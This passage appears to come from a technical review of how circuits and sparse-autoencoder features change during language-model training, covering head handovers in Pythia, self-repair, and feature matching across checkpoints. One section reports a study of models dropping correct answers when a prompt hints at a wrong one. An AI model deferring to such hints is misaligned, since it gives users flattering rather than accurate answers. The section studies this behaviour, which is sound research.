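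Xu argues that head (6,1) moved from one step of the induction procedure to another, because the model has to find the earlier A before it can copy what followed. Head (3,15) supports this argument, because it was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint tested and never qualified as an induction head, yet removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with an average of about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The ablations show that these heads matter for induction. They don't show which later heads use their output, but path patching could.

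By the earlier definitions, Pythia-1b's three heads lost their role in induction, while head (6,1) changed role within the same mechanism. The sample is small, with one training run per model, and only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way. Xu warns that a single random control can shift by several points when accuracy is this low, so Xu used four to eight controls for each comparison.

The heads that joined OLMoE's circuit late already had some effect before they passed the cut-off. Removing them caused a drop of 1.7 points when the circuit first formed and 4.3 points at the end. This looks like a gradual handover, but Xu did not examine whether the old and new heads used the same inputs, although a study of a different task did.

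### From one head to another in the agreement circuit

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and ten runs of Pythia-410m. The test sentences come in pairs, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", which differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The model has to prefer "is" after the first and "are" after the second, though "doctors" is plural in both.

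Pythia-1b learned this early in training. Up to step 512, it got both sentences of a pair right less than 2% of the time. Its accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training.

To find the heads that carry the subject's number to the end of the sentence, Yao and colleagues used two interventions. Let $G^b$ be the average log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one on the original sentences, and $G^s$ the same difference, with the verbs in the same order, on their partners. $G^s$ is negative if the model knows the answer. Necessity measures how much of the preference disappears when a head's output is replaced by its average:

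$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G^b - G^{\text{avg}}}{G^b}$$

Li and Subramani's measure of the same name also subtracted the effect of a random removal, which this one doesn't. Sufficiency measures how far the preference moves towards that of the partner sentence when the head receives the output it had there:

$$\text{Suff} = \frac{G^b - G^{\text{swap}}}{G^b - G^s}$$

For example, the finished model has a $G^b$ of 3.48 and a $G^s$ of −3.48. Averaging the output of head (13,7) lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Swapping in the head's output from the partner sentence changes the gap to −1.25, which is 68% of the way from 3.48 to −3.48.

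The table gives the lower of the two measures for the three main heads, labelled L15 H7, L15 H2 and L13 H7 in the paper.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Head (15,7) | Head (15,2) | Head (13,7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 42.5% | 48.4% | below 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 17 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 38 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
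| 50,000 | 105 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 300 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Head (13,7) overtook head (15,7) between steps 8,000 and 18,000, long after the model had learned the task. Head (15,7)'s score fell too much to be explained by growth in the gap. Each score is a share of that gap, which was 3.21 at step 2,000 and 3.48 at the end. These checkpoints don't include the damaged Pythia-1B file at step 116,000.

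The leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of the ten Pythia-410m runs. In the other four, the same head led at both checkpoints, but the set of the three strongest heads changed.

### The neurons that feed both routes

The information these heads carry comes largely from MLP neurons at the subject's position. Yao and colleagues ranked these neurons by relevance patching, then estimated how many of the top ones were needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, the number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 83 at step 5,000, 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. It was 41 at step 50,000 and 31 at the end of training.

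Most neurons in the smaller sets were also in the larger ones. Of the 83 neurons at step 5,000, 70 were among the 555 at step 2,000. Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons, so random sets of those sizes would share fewer than one neuron on average. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were in the set from step 8,000, and 18 of them were in the final set. The leading head changed during this period, but the neurons at the subject largely stayed the same.

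Yao and colleagues then tested which head each neuron acted through. They gave one neuron the activation it had in the partner sentence and measured the effect on the verb. They repeated the swap while holding fixed what one head read from that position, so that the neuron could not act through that head. The difference is the part of the effect that passed through the head:

$$R_{n \to h} = \text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n;\ h\ \text{blocked})$$

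Suppose swapping a neuron's activation moves the model's preference 4% of the way to its preference on the partner sentence, but only 1% when head (15,7) is blocked. Three quarters of the neuron's effect then passes through that head. For neurons that come after a head, Yao and colleagues swapped the head's output and then restored the neuron's original activation.

They did this for the 32 highest-ranked neurons at each of three positions: the subject, the preposition and the end of the sentence. Early in training, the neurons that acted through either head did so mainly through head (15,7). Later, neurons before layer 13 acted partly through each head, and by the end most acted through head (13,7).

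This can happen even if the neurons haven't changed, because any head in a later layer can read their output. The only change may be in what the heads read.

The new route also works somewhat differently from the old one. Head (15,7) took the subject's number almost entirely from the subject's position. By the end, head (13,7) also took it from the preposition, which had about half the effect of the subject. Because head (13,7) is two layers earlier, neurons in later layers can also process its output. Yao and colleagues built a small circuit around this head by hand, with ten neurons before it and eight after. Three of the eight raise the score of the right verb and five lower it. The circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. The role stayed the same, but an explanation of the old route would get several details of the new one wrong.

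### Handover or independent origin

At step 8,000, heads (15,7) and (13,7) both carried the subject's grammatical number, so by the biologists' conjunction test neither is a continuation of the other. Within a training run, the heads' different addresses already show this, so the test is more useful for features, which have no fixed address from one checkpoint to the next. If an early feature has two good matches in a later dictionary, and both are active on the same inputs, at most one can be a continuation of the early feature. The early feature may also have split into the two.

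Two different heads can still share a role. From about step 5,000 to step 50,000, the two heads carried the same information in parallel. If training had stopped at step 8,000, a researcher would have reported that the circuit had gained a head. The change counts as a handover only because head (15,7) later lost nearly all of its effect. Head (15,2) kept a smaller share throughout, so it counts as persisting in the same circuit. A researcher therefore has to classify each head separately and state which two checkpoints the classification compares.

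The exchange meets the definition of a handover, because head (13,7) had almost no effect on agreement at step 1,000 and head (15,7) had very little by the end. But two heads can exchange a role even if neither helped the other to form, so these two may have formed independently.

The shared neurons are evidence that the route through head (13,7) did not arise entirely independently of the old mechanism. They were passing the subject's number to head (15,7) before head (13,7) had any measurable effect, and the route through head (13,7) later took its input from the same neurons. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit served as a scaffold for the later, sparser one, though they leave the cause to future work.

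The evidence is weaker for the heads. Once the neurons had made the number available in the residual stream, head (13,7) might have learned to read it even if head (15,7) had never existed, and the shared neurons would look the same either way.

Pythia-410m runs 3 and 4 may be examples of a more independent origin. In both runs, the training loss jumped suddenly late in training. None of the 12 neurons that run 3 relied on at step 50,000 were in its final set, and in run 4, only 1 of 35 remained. Run 4 had also lost much of its ability to do the task and had to relearn it. In the other eight runs, the sets of neurons after step 8,000 mostly overlapped heavily. The new mechanisms in runs 3 and 4 probably developed much less from the old ones, but a researcher would have to trace how they formed to be sure.

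To find out whether head (15,7) helped head (13,7) form, a researcher could restart Pythia-1b from step 2,000 and continue on the same data in the same order, but with head (15,7)'s output replaced by its average. If head (13,7) takes up the role on the original schedule, it did not need head (15,7). If it takes up the role sooner, head (15,7) was probably holding it back by already supplying the signal. If it never takes up the role, head (15,7) may have helped it form, unless another head, such as (15,2), took the role instead.

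She would need an unaltered restart for comparison, and another in which she averages an unrelated head. Because the leading head varies between runs, she should also repeat the experiment with several data orders. Blocking the shared neurons in a similar experiment would test whether head (13,7) depended on them.

### Backup heads as a possible cause

Self-repair may help explain how one head takes over a job from another. A model with a backup head could lose its main head and still do the job, and training could then strengthen the backup. Tigges and colleagues raised self-repair as a possible factor in Pythia-160m but did not test it.

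There is good evidence that finished models compensate for damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for single heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of its training text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model restored some but not all of the ablated head's effect.

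This kind of compensation can't explain why head (13,7) replaced head (15,7). A transformer computes layer 13 before layer 15, so ablating head (15,7) cannot change what head (13,7) does on the same input, and head (13,7) could not have been its backup in the usual sense. The same argument applies to four of the six Pythia-410m runs in which the leading head changed, because the new leading head was in the same layer as the old one or an earlier one. In the other two runs, the new leading head was in a later layer and could have started as a backup.

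In Pythia-1b, head (15,7) may instead have become a backup for head (13,7). Once head (13,7), two layers earlier, supplied the grammatical number, head (15,7) had less left to contribute. A researcher could test this by ablating head (13,7) in the finished model and measuring head (15,7) again. If head (15,7)'s effect returned, it would have changed from a main head to a backup rather than lost its function. Any compensation is only partial, because replacing head (13,7)'s output with its average removes two thirds of the model's preference for the right verb.

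*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to measure how much a suspected backup contributes. With $S$ as the set of ablated heads, $u$ as the suspected backup and $m$ as performance,

$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } u)$$

Freezing $u$ prevents it from responding to the ablation, so any further drop in performance is the amount $u$ had been restoring. The paper also proposes a score that predicts which heads will do this. The score was positively related to the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, which covered name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. Taking the measurement at step 2,000 and again at the end of training would show whether later backups became main heads. This question is still open because the published evidence on self-repair comes mostly from finished models.

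Performance can also appear to recover without any head taking over the job. *Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguishes two responses when researchers ablate the name-movers in GPT-2 small. Backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it. Negative heads, which normally lower that name's score, attend to it less and so lower its score less.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition behind apparent self-repair is already present in the intact model. On the John and Mary task, the paper found seven heads that follow its proposed rule, and all seven act as counterweights rather than as spare name-movers that could take over the role. Ablating what they oppose also weakens their opposition, so performance falls by less than expected.

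Self-repair also makes it harder to establish that a head has lost its function. Xu found that removing Pythia-1b's former induction heads had no effect, but this could in principle be because other heads compensated. Removing the former and current induction heads together would be a stronger test than removing either group alone.

### Heads that stay while their effect changes

A mechanism's effect can also change while its heads stay the same. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". It compares base models with versions that have gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

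In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the outputs of eight heads with those they produce without the hint reversed 69–92% of the answers the hint had changed, across four kinds of hint. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The heads fall roughly into "readers", which attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and "writers", which attend elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer.

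The clearest evidence that post-training did not create this mechanism comes from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. In chat format, the base model rarely answered correctly, so it had few correct answers to abandon. When Gupta and colleagues placed eight unrelated user-assistant exchanges before each question, the model began to follow hints without any training. Restoring six heads chosen from the finished assistant reversed 53% of the resulting changes, compared with an average of 2% for random sets of heads, so the same heads could already do the job with the base model's weights.

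Gupta and colleagues also copied weights between versions of a model. Models from one training lineage share their internal coordinates, so a head from one version can often work in another. They put the base model's query and output weights, which help determine where a head attends and what it writes, into the readers and writers of Tulu-3-8B, an assistant built on the same Llama base. The assistant then followed hints on 81–82% of the questions, compared with 80% before. Moving the assistant's first 12 layers into the base model raised the base model's rate of following hints from 21% to 90%, so copying weights could change behaviour in this setup. Post-training had therefore changed the model's behaviour mainly by changing something other than the query and output weights of the readers and writers.

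The last stage of post-training, reinforcement learning, made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues ran the checkpoint before this stage with attention patterns from the checkpoint after it, and the reverse. They replaced the patterns in only the six layers just below the readers. If $S$ is how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong option, the share of the difference that the swap transfers is

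$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

An $M$ of 1 would mean the swap accounts for the whole difference. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both directions. The readers and writers stayed in place, and much of the change came from attention in the layers before them.

Gupta and colleagues ran the controls twice. In the first run, two random sets of layers in Tulu transferred 0.63–0.74 of the difference, nearly as much as the chosen layers. This broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer. The researchers then tested twenty new random sets for each model, excluding the circuit's layers, and all of them transferred less than 0.3. They noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the results, so that part of the explanation needs a new test.

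The result applies mostly to multiple-choice questions. When models answered freely, restoring the heads reversed only 15.6% of changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama. Also, only some of each head's weights were copied, so post-training may still have altered the heads in other ways.

Copying weights could also help explain the handover in Pythia-1b. Suppose a researcher puts head (15,7)'s weights from step 2,000 into the finished model. If the head carries the subject's number again, it had stopped doing so because its own weights changed. If it doesn't, the cause may lie in other parts of the model, or the model's internal coordinates may have drifted too far over 141,000 steps for the old weights to work. To check for drift, she could first copy the weights across shorter intervals.

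## Matching features between separately trained sparse autoencoders

Features in separately trained SAEs don't share a common index, so researchers have to pair them by similarity and decide how similar two features must be to count as a match. They can compare the inputs that activate each feature or the features' decoder directions. The two comparisons sometimes produce different pairs.

### Firing and direction

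To match features by firing, the researcher runs both checkpoints on the same text and records how strongly each feature responds to each token. If $a_u(s)$ is the activation of early feature $u$ on token $s$, and $b_v(s)$ is that of late feature $v$, their similarity is the correlation

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)(b_v(s)-\bar b_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (b_v(s)-\bar b_v)^2}}$$

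where the bars denote averages over tokens. To match by direction, she computes the cosine between the two decoder directions, which requires no text.

Comparing only the tokens that features fire on, or only the vectors they write, can miss differences between them. Two features can fire on the same tokens but write different vectors, so later layers receive different signals. They can also write the same vector on different tokens.

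Matching features by direction can also fail when they come from different checkpoints. Rotating the whole residual stream need not change a model's behaviour, so a feature's direction could change during training while its function stays the same. Matching features by when they fire avoids this problem, so it is the better way to find a feature's counterpart at a distant checkpoint. Direction matters more if the researcher wants to reuse the old feature, for example by adding its direction to the model's activations to steer the output.

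### One-to-one assignment

The simplest procedure pairs each early feature with the late feature most similar to it, but several early features may then share one partner. Most studies instead use the Hungarian algorithm (Kuhn, 1955), which compares every early feature with every late one and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The researcher then discards every pair whose similarity is below a threshold. Unpaired early features count as lost, and unpaired late features count as new.

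In this invented example, three early features (E1 to E3) meet three late ones (L1 to L3).

| | Firing: L1 | Firing: L2 | Firing: L3 | Direction: L1 | Direction: L2 | Direction: L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| E2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| E3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

When features are compared by their firing, the best pairing is E1 with L1, E2 with L2 and E3 with L3, for a total similarity of 1.65. The next best pairing totals 1.10. E2 is slightly more similar to L1 than to L2, but pairing E2 with L1 would leave E1 with a very poor match. With a threshold of 0.5, the first two pairs pass and the third fails, so the researcher would report that E3 disappeared and L3 was new.

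When features are matched by direction, the best pairing is E1 with L2, E2 with L1 and E3 with L3, for a total of 2.27. All three pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. She would now report that every feature persisted, and the matches for E1 and E2 would be swapped.

If her claim is that two features have the same effect, she needs agreement in both respects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula that combines them. Suppose she removes one feature's contribution from a layer and, separately, removes the contribution of its match. The squared difference between the two changes, as a fraction of the first change, is

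$$\text{error} = 1 + q^2 - 2qc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' lists of activations, and $q$ is the strength of the match's activations relative to the original's. An error of 0 means the two removals are identical, and a match that never fired would have an error of 1.

For features that fire rarely, $\rho$ is close to the correlation. If all the features in the example fire equally strongly, pairing E1 with L1 gives an error of about $2 - 2(0.30)(0.80) = 1.52$, and pairing it with L2 gives 1.85. Both are worse than no match. Even a pair that scores 0.9 on both measures has an error of 0.38, above Li's limit of 0.25 for calling two effects the same. The formula assumes that both features belong to one model, so any rotation of the activations between checkpoints would also count as a difference.

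Li also showed that matching features by decoder direction alone can be misleading. Li copied trained SAEs, keeping every decoder direction in place but shuffling the encoders paired with them. Every feature still matched its copy with a cosine of 1, but removing the copy did not have nearly the same effect as removing the original in any of 640 pairs.

### Warm-started dictionaries and feature drift

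Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, avoided the matching step by starting each later checkpoint's SAE from the trained weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. A feature keeps its number throughout, so feature 20242 at one checkpoint is, by construction, the successor of feature 20242 at the previous one.

Warm starting also takes little compute. For layer 4 of Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million. They used every checkpoint up to step 22,000 and about every fifth one after that.

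Each feature was interpreted by reading the text that activated it most. In the untrained model, feature 20242 responded to the word "firm" in both of its main senses, as in "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, the text that activated it most was all about companies. Some other features each responded to the same token throughout training, while others began as noise and came to respond to a group of related words.

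Xu and colleagues then compared each feature's decoder direction with its final direction. The cosine similarities started low, rose quickly in the middle of training and levelled off near the end. They call this change in direction feature drift. It continued even in features whose meaning already looked settled, so a feature could apparently keep responding to the same thing while its decoder direction changed.

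Warm starting makes features look more continuous. If the model did not change between two checkpoints, a warm-started SAE would begin with a good solution and barely change, so nearly every feature would seem to persist. By contrast, the two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on one unchanged model from different random starts shared only 42% of their features. An inherited feature may therefore survive because the SAE started with it, even though a fresh SAE would never have found it.

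Warm starting favours continuity between SAEs, so a change that appears despite it is stronger evidence that the model changed. But each new SAE also receives extra training, which could rotate its feature directions even if the model had not changed. A researcher can measure this effect by training the SAE on the same checkpoint for another 15 million tokens. Only drift beyond what this control produces is evidence of a change in the model.

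Xu and colleagues found that a warm-started SAE at the final checkpoint reconstructed activations about as well as one trained there from scratch. This shows that the warm-started SAE is good, but two SAEs can reconstruct equally well with different features. The researchers also ran the procedure backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found the same general trends. This addresses the concern that early features use up the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. It doesn't measure the effect of inheriting weights, because each SAE in the backward series also starts from the previous one's weights. Matching the forward and backward SAEs at a middle checkpoint would be more informative, because they would have reached it from opposite ends.

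Xu and colleagues justify warm starting with a proof that, under certain conditions, a small enough learning rate changes a layer's activations only slightly in one training step. Their checkpoints are mostly 1,000 or 5,000 steps apart, so the activations can change far more between one SAE and the next. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, all activations briefly pointed in almost the same direction, which disrupted tracking. Xu and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and present the method as a way to study how features develop, without claiming that it strictly tracks each one.

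### Independent dictionaries at seven checkpoints

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained every SAE independently and matched the features afterwards. They used Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint of each model, they trained one SAE on each of four layers, for 56 in all. Each SAE could use 32 features per token.

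One study matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by comparing how they fired on 20,000 tokens. It paired features with the Hungarian algorithm and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A chain of accepted matches formed a lineage, and a lineage that was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0 was called a persistent carrier. The study found 51 persistent carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

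These counts cover only common features, those that fired on at least 0.5% of tokens (100 of the 20,000). The four SAEs for the finished Pythia-160M had room for 196,608 features, and 2,408 met this threshold. A feature for French surnames that fired on one token in a thousand would be excluded.

The definition also seems to include an unstated condition. Stecher and colleagues report that 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M had lineages that lasted to the end of training. With 3,198 active features at that step, a quarter is about 800, so roughly 340 lineages should have survived, far more than 51. An appendix describes the persistent features as "root-level", meaning they fire across the contexts of many narrower features. This condition may explain the smaller number.

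At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 persistent features were already present in Pythia-160M and 29 of the 49 in Pythia-410M. About a third of the persistent features were weakly active in the untrained models.

A classifier that used only firing patterns at step 1,000 could partly predict which features would persist. Given one feature that persisted and one that did not, it ranked the persistent one higher about 80% of the time. But persistent features are rare, and only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest in Pythia-160M persisted.

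Only 0.6% of the narrowest quarter of features at step 1,000 lasted to the end, a much lower share than for broad features. Some of that gap may come from the matching. A feature that fires on 100 tokens gives a much less reliable correlation than one that fires on 2,000, and separately trained SAEs may also recover broad features more consistently.

### The cost of removing the persistent features

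To test whether the finished model depends on these features, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once, in all four layers, and measured how much the model's cross-entropy rose, in nats. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so it rises as predictions get worse. A rise of 0.90 nats means that this probability typically falls by a factor of about 2.5.

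They compared two other groups of about the same size. The first contained features from the same layers that were similarly broad but had not persisted. The second contained features that fired about as often but had no narrower features nested within them. The table shows how much removing each group hurt the model's performance, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
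|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similarly broad, not persistent | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Without nested features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the first two groups overlap widely, so it is unclear how much persistence adds. An interval for the difference between the groups would be more informative. Stecher and colleagues also say that removing the persistent features harms performance about 91 times as much as removing those without nested features. That ratio means little because the smaller harm is indistinguishable from zero.

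The intervals are much tighter in Pythia-410M, and the persistent features clearly matter more than either comparison group. But the contrast with the third group is weaker, 0.52 against 0.24. That group was meant as a baseline for the damage from removing unimportant features, yet removing it did more damage than removing the broad features that had not persisted. The results from the larger model therefore support a link between persistence and importance, but not the idea that breadth makes a feature important.

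A further test on Pythia-160M suggests that the effect of removing persistent features comes mostly from those that are hard to label. Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 persistent features by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 with unclear labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats, although the interval ran from 0.06 to 2.55. Many of these 19 respond to characters that the software failed to decode or to fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Removing the 32 features with clearer labels, such as those for word endings and for words that open a sentence, raised the loss by 0.001 nats.

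Stecher and colleagues argue that this answers the objection that the persistent features merely reflect how the model splits text into tokens, but it seems to strengthen that objection, because without the poorly understood features there is no measurable harm left to explain. Those 32 features may still matter in ways this test missed, for example if other features compensate for their removal.

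### Restoring the early decoder directions

Stecher and colleagues found that at step 1,000, the persistent features' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to their final directions. They conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction.

This result is partly due to how the features were selected. Stecher and colleagues chose features whose firing matched from one checkpoint to the next, which nearly guaranteed stable firing but did not favour stable directions. Xu and colleagues' finding has a similar limitation, since they counted a feature as formed only once its meaning had stopped changing. To balance the comparison, a researcher could also select features with stable directions and measure how much their firing changed.

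To test whether the change in direction mattered, Stecher and colleagues replaced each persistent feature's decoder direction in the finished model with the one it had at step 1,000, and changed nothing else. Each feature still fired on the same tokens but wrote its old direction. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than deleting the features did.

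Li's formula makes this result less surprising. If the old direction is unrelated to the new one, $c$ is close to 0 while $\rho$ and $q$ stay at 1, so the error is 2, compared with 1 for deleting the feature. An unrelated direction removes the useful signal and adds a useless one, so it should do at least as much damage as deletion. The experiment shows that the early directions were of almost no use to the finished model, even though the features matched by firing. A steering vector or edit built from the early feature might therefore no longer work.

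The feature may have done the same job in the early and finished models despite its change in direction, because training could have rotated the model's activations. Restoring only the early encoders, which detect the features, increased the loss by 0.58 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.44 nats in Pythia-410M. If the activations had stayed in the same coordinates, encoders for features whose firing barely changed should have kept working reasonably well. Their failure is consistent with a rotation, but it could also have arisen because the early and late SAEs were trained separately.

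An additional control would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could train a second SAE on the finished model, match its features to the first SAE's by when they fire, and transplant its decoder directions instead. Both SAEs would come from the same checkpoint, so a change in the model could not explain any rise in loss. If this transplant also raised the loss by about 0.9 nats, most of the original effect would come from disagreement between SAEs. If the loss barely rose, the original effect would come from a change in the model.

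### Short training and the failed layer

Each SAE in this study trained on only 256,000 tokens (4,000 steps of 64 tokens), though an appendix gives the figure as 128,000. Each SAE for Pythia-160M has 49,152 features, of which 32 can fire on a token, so the average feature would fire about 167 times over 256,000 tokens. Many features may still have been close to their random starting values.

Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random starts and with a larger training budget. Across random starts, the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%. But two runs could each yield about 50 persistent features without yielding the same ones, so the stable count doesn't show that the individual features are reproducible.

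In Pythia-160M, the method also failed at layer 11, the last layer. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39, and those that remained fired on every token. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction damaged the finished model more than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much training hardly increased the number of features, so short training was not the main cause.

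Most of the variation in the activations had collapsed into about 13 dimensions, and a few unusually large values had disappeared. The model's overall performance kept improving during this period. A researcher who counted only lost features might wrongly conclude that layer 11 had stopped doing most of its computation, because her sparse autoencoder could no longer describe it.

This failure may also affect the ablation results. Stecher and colleagues measured the effect of each ablation relative to a model with SAE reconstructions already in place. If those reconstructions included layer 11, as their description suggests, the baseline for Pythia-160M was already badly damaged. That could be one reason its confidence intervals are about ten times as wide as those for Pythia-410M.

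### How often two dictionaries of one checkpoint disagree

Two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint can learn different features, so some mismatches in any comparison between checkpoints may not reflect changes in the model. The study does not report how often features match between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, so it is unclear how many of the lost lineages reflect such changes.

Paulo and Belrose's 42% was an early estimate. Later studies use a strict form of their approach, running the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both runs match it to the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7.

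The noise floor can be far worse by this standard. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs from three random starts on layer 3 of Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, and fewer than 2% of the active features were shared. The model, layer, SAE settings and number of random starts all differ from Paulo and Belrose's, so it is hard to say what caused the gap. Because the results vary so widely, researchers have to measure the noise floor for their own SAEs.

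Jedryszek and Crook raised the share of reproducible features from about 2% to about 35% by adding a penalty on large weights during training. But the penalty also disabled most of the dictionary. At one setting, the number of active features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of reproducible features rose much less than the percentage did, from about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would do nearly as well, but they did not test one.

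A small, reproducible dictionary would make matching across checkpoints easier, but it might leave out the feature the researcher wanted to follow. If the penalty disabled different features at different checkpoints, some would seem to appear and disappear for that reason alone.

### The effect of the training budget

More training data makes SAEs more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for two kinds of SAE on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "shared" means both cosines also exceed 0.7.

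| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found reproducible features, which is why Xu and colleagues' comparison at the final checkpoint was inconclusive. Stecher and colleagues trained their SAEs with about a twentieth of the smallest budget in the table and used a different matching rule, so these figures can't be used to determine their noise floor, though it may well be high.

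The study's examples show why a threshold is necessary. In one poorly aligned pair, the Hungarian algorithm matched a feature for the word "average" with one for mathematical formatting. In a moderately aligned pair, it matched a feature for medical vocabulary with one for code and mathematical expressions. Only in the well-aligned pair were both SAEs' features for the same thing, comparative words such as those that come before "than".

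Even these figures may overstate how well independent SAEs agree. In two of the three examples, the matched features have the same number in both SAEs, such as 2782. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, the shared start could have preserved matches, as a warm start does.

### Comparing what matched features do

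Cosines measure a feature's effect only indirectly. In the study that supplied the formula above, Li removed a feature from one SAE, separately removed its match from another, and compared the changes in the model's final output. A pair passed if the squared size of the difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. The models were vision encoders, which turn images into vectors, so pass rates may differ for language models.

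For each of three combinations of model, layer and SAE size, Li trained five SAEs from different random starts and tested 2,560 matched pairs.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

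When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed the test, so passing is good evidence that two features correspond. Every pair in the table that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with such cosines failed, including 208 of 512 in the first row.

A stricter rule, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, predicted the outcome much better and was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs. So for claims about effects, the usual decoder threshold of 0.7 is too low, at least in these models. Applying the error formula at the layer itself was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs. It also takes less compute than the full test, because the later layers don't have to run.

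Even the formula can be wrong about the output. For one pair, removing either feature changed the edited layer in nearly the same way, with an error of 0.18, but the error at the output was 0.45, presumably because later layers amplified the small difference. The disagreement persisted on new images.

### One feature matched by several

One-to-one matching fails when one SAE uses several features to represent what another represents with one. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) trained SAEs from six random starts on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a language model. For each start, it calculated an attribution graph, a table of how strongly each layer 3 feature influences each layer 4 feature.

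Li then tried to reconstruct one SAE's graph from another's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than predicting that no feature influences any other. The average score was 0.22 with one-to-one matching and 0.57 when a feature could correspond to a weighted combination of several. Only 20% of decoder directions had an adequate counterpart in a single feature of the other SAE.

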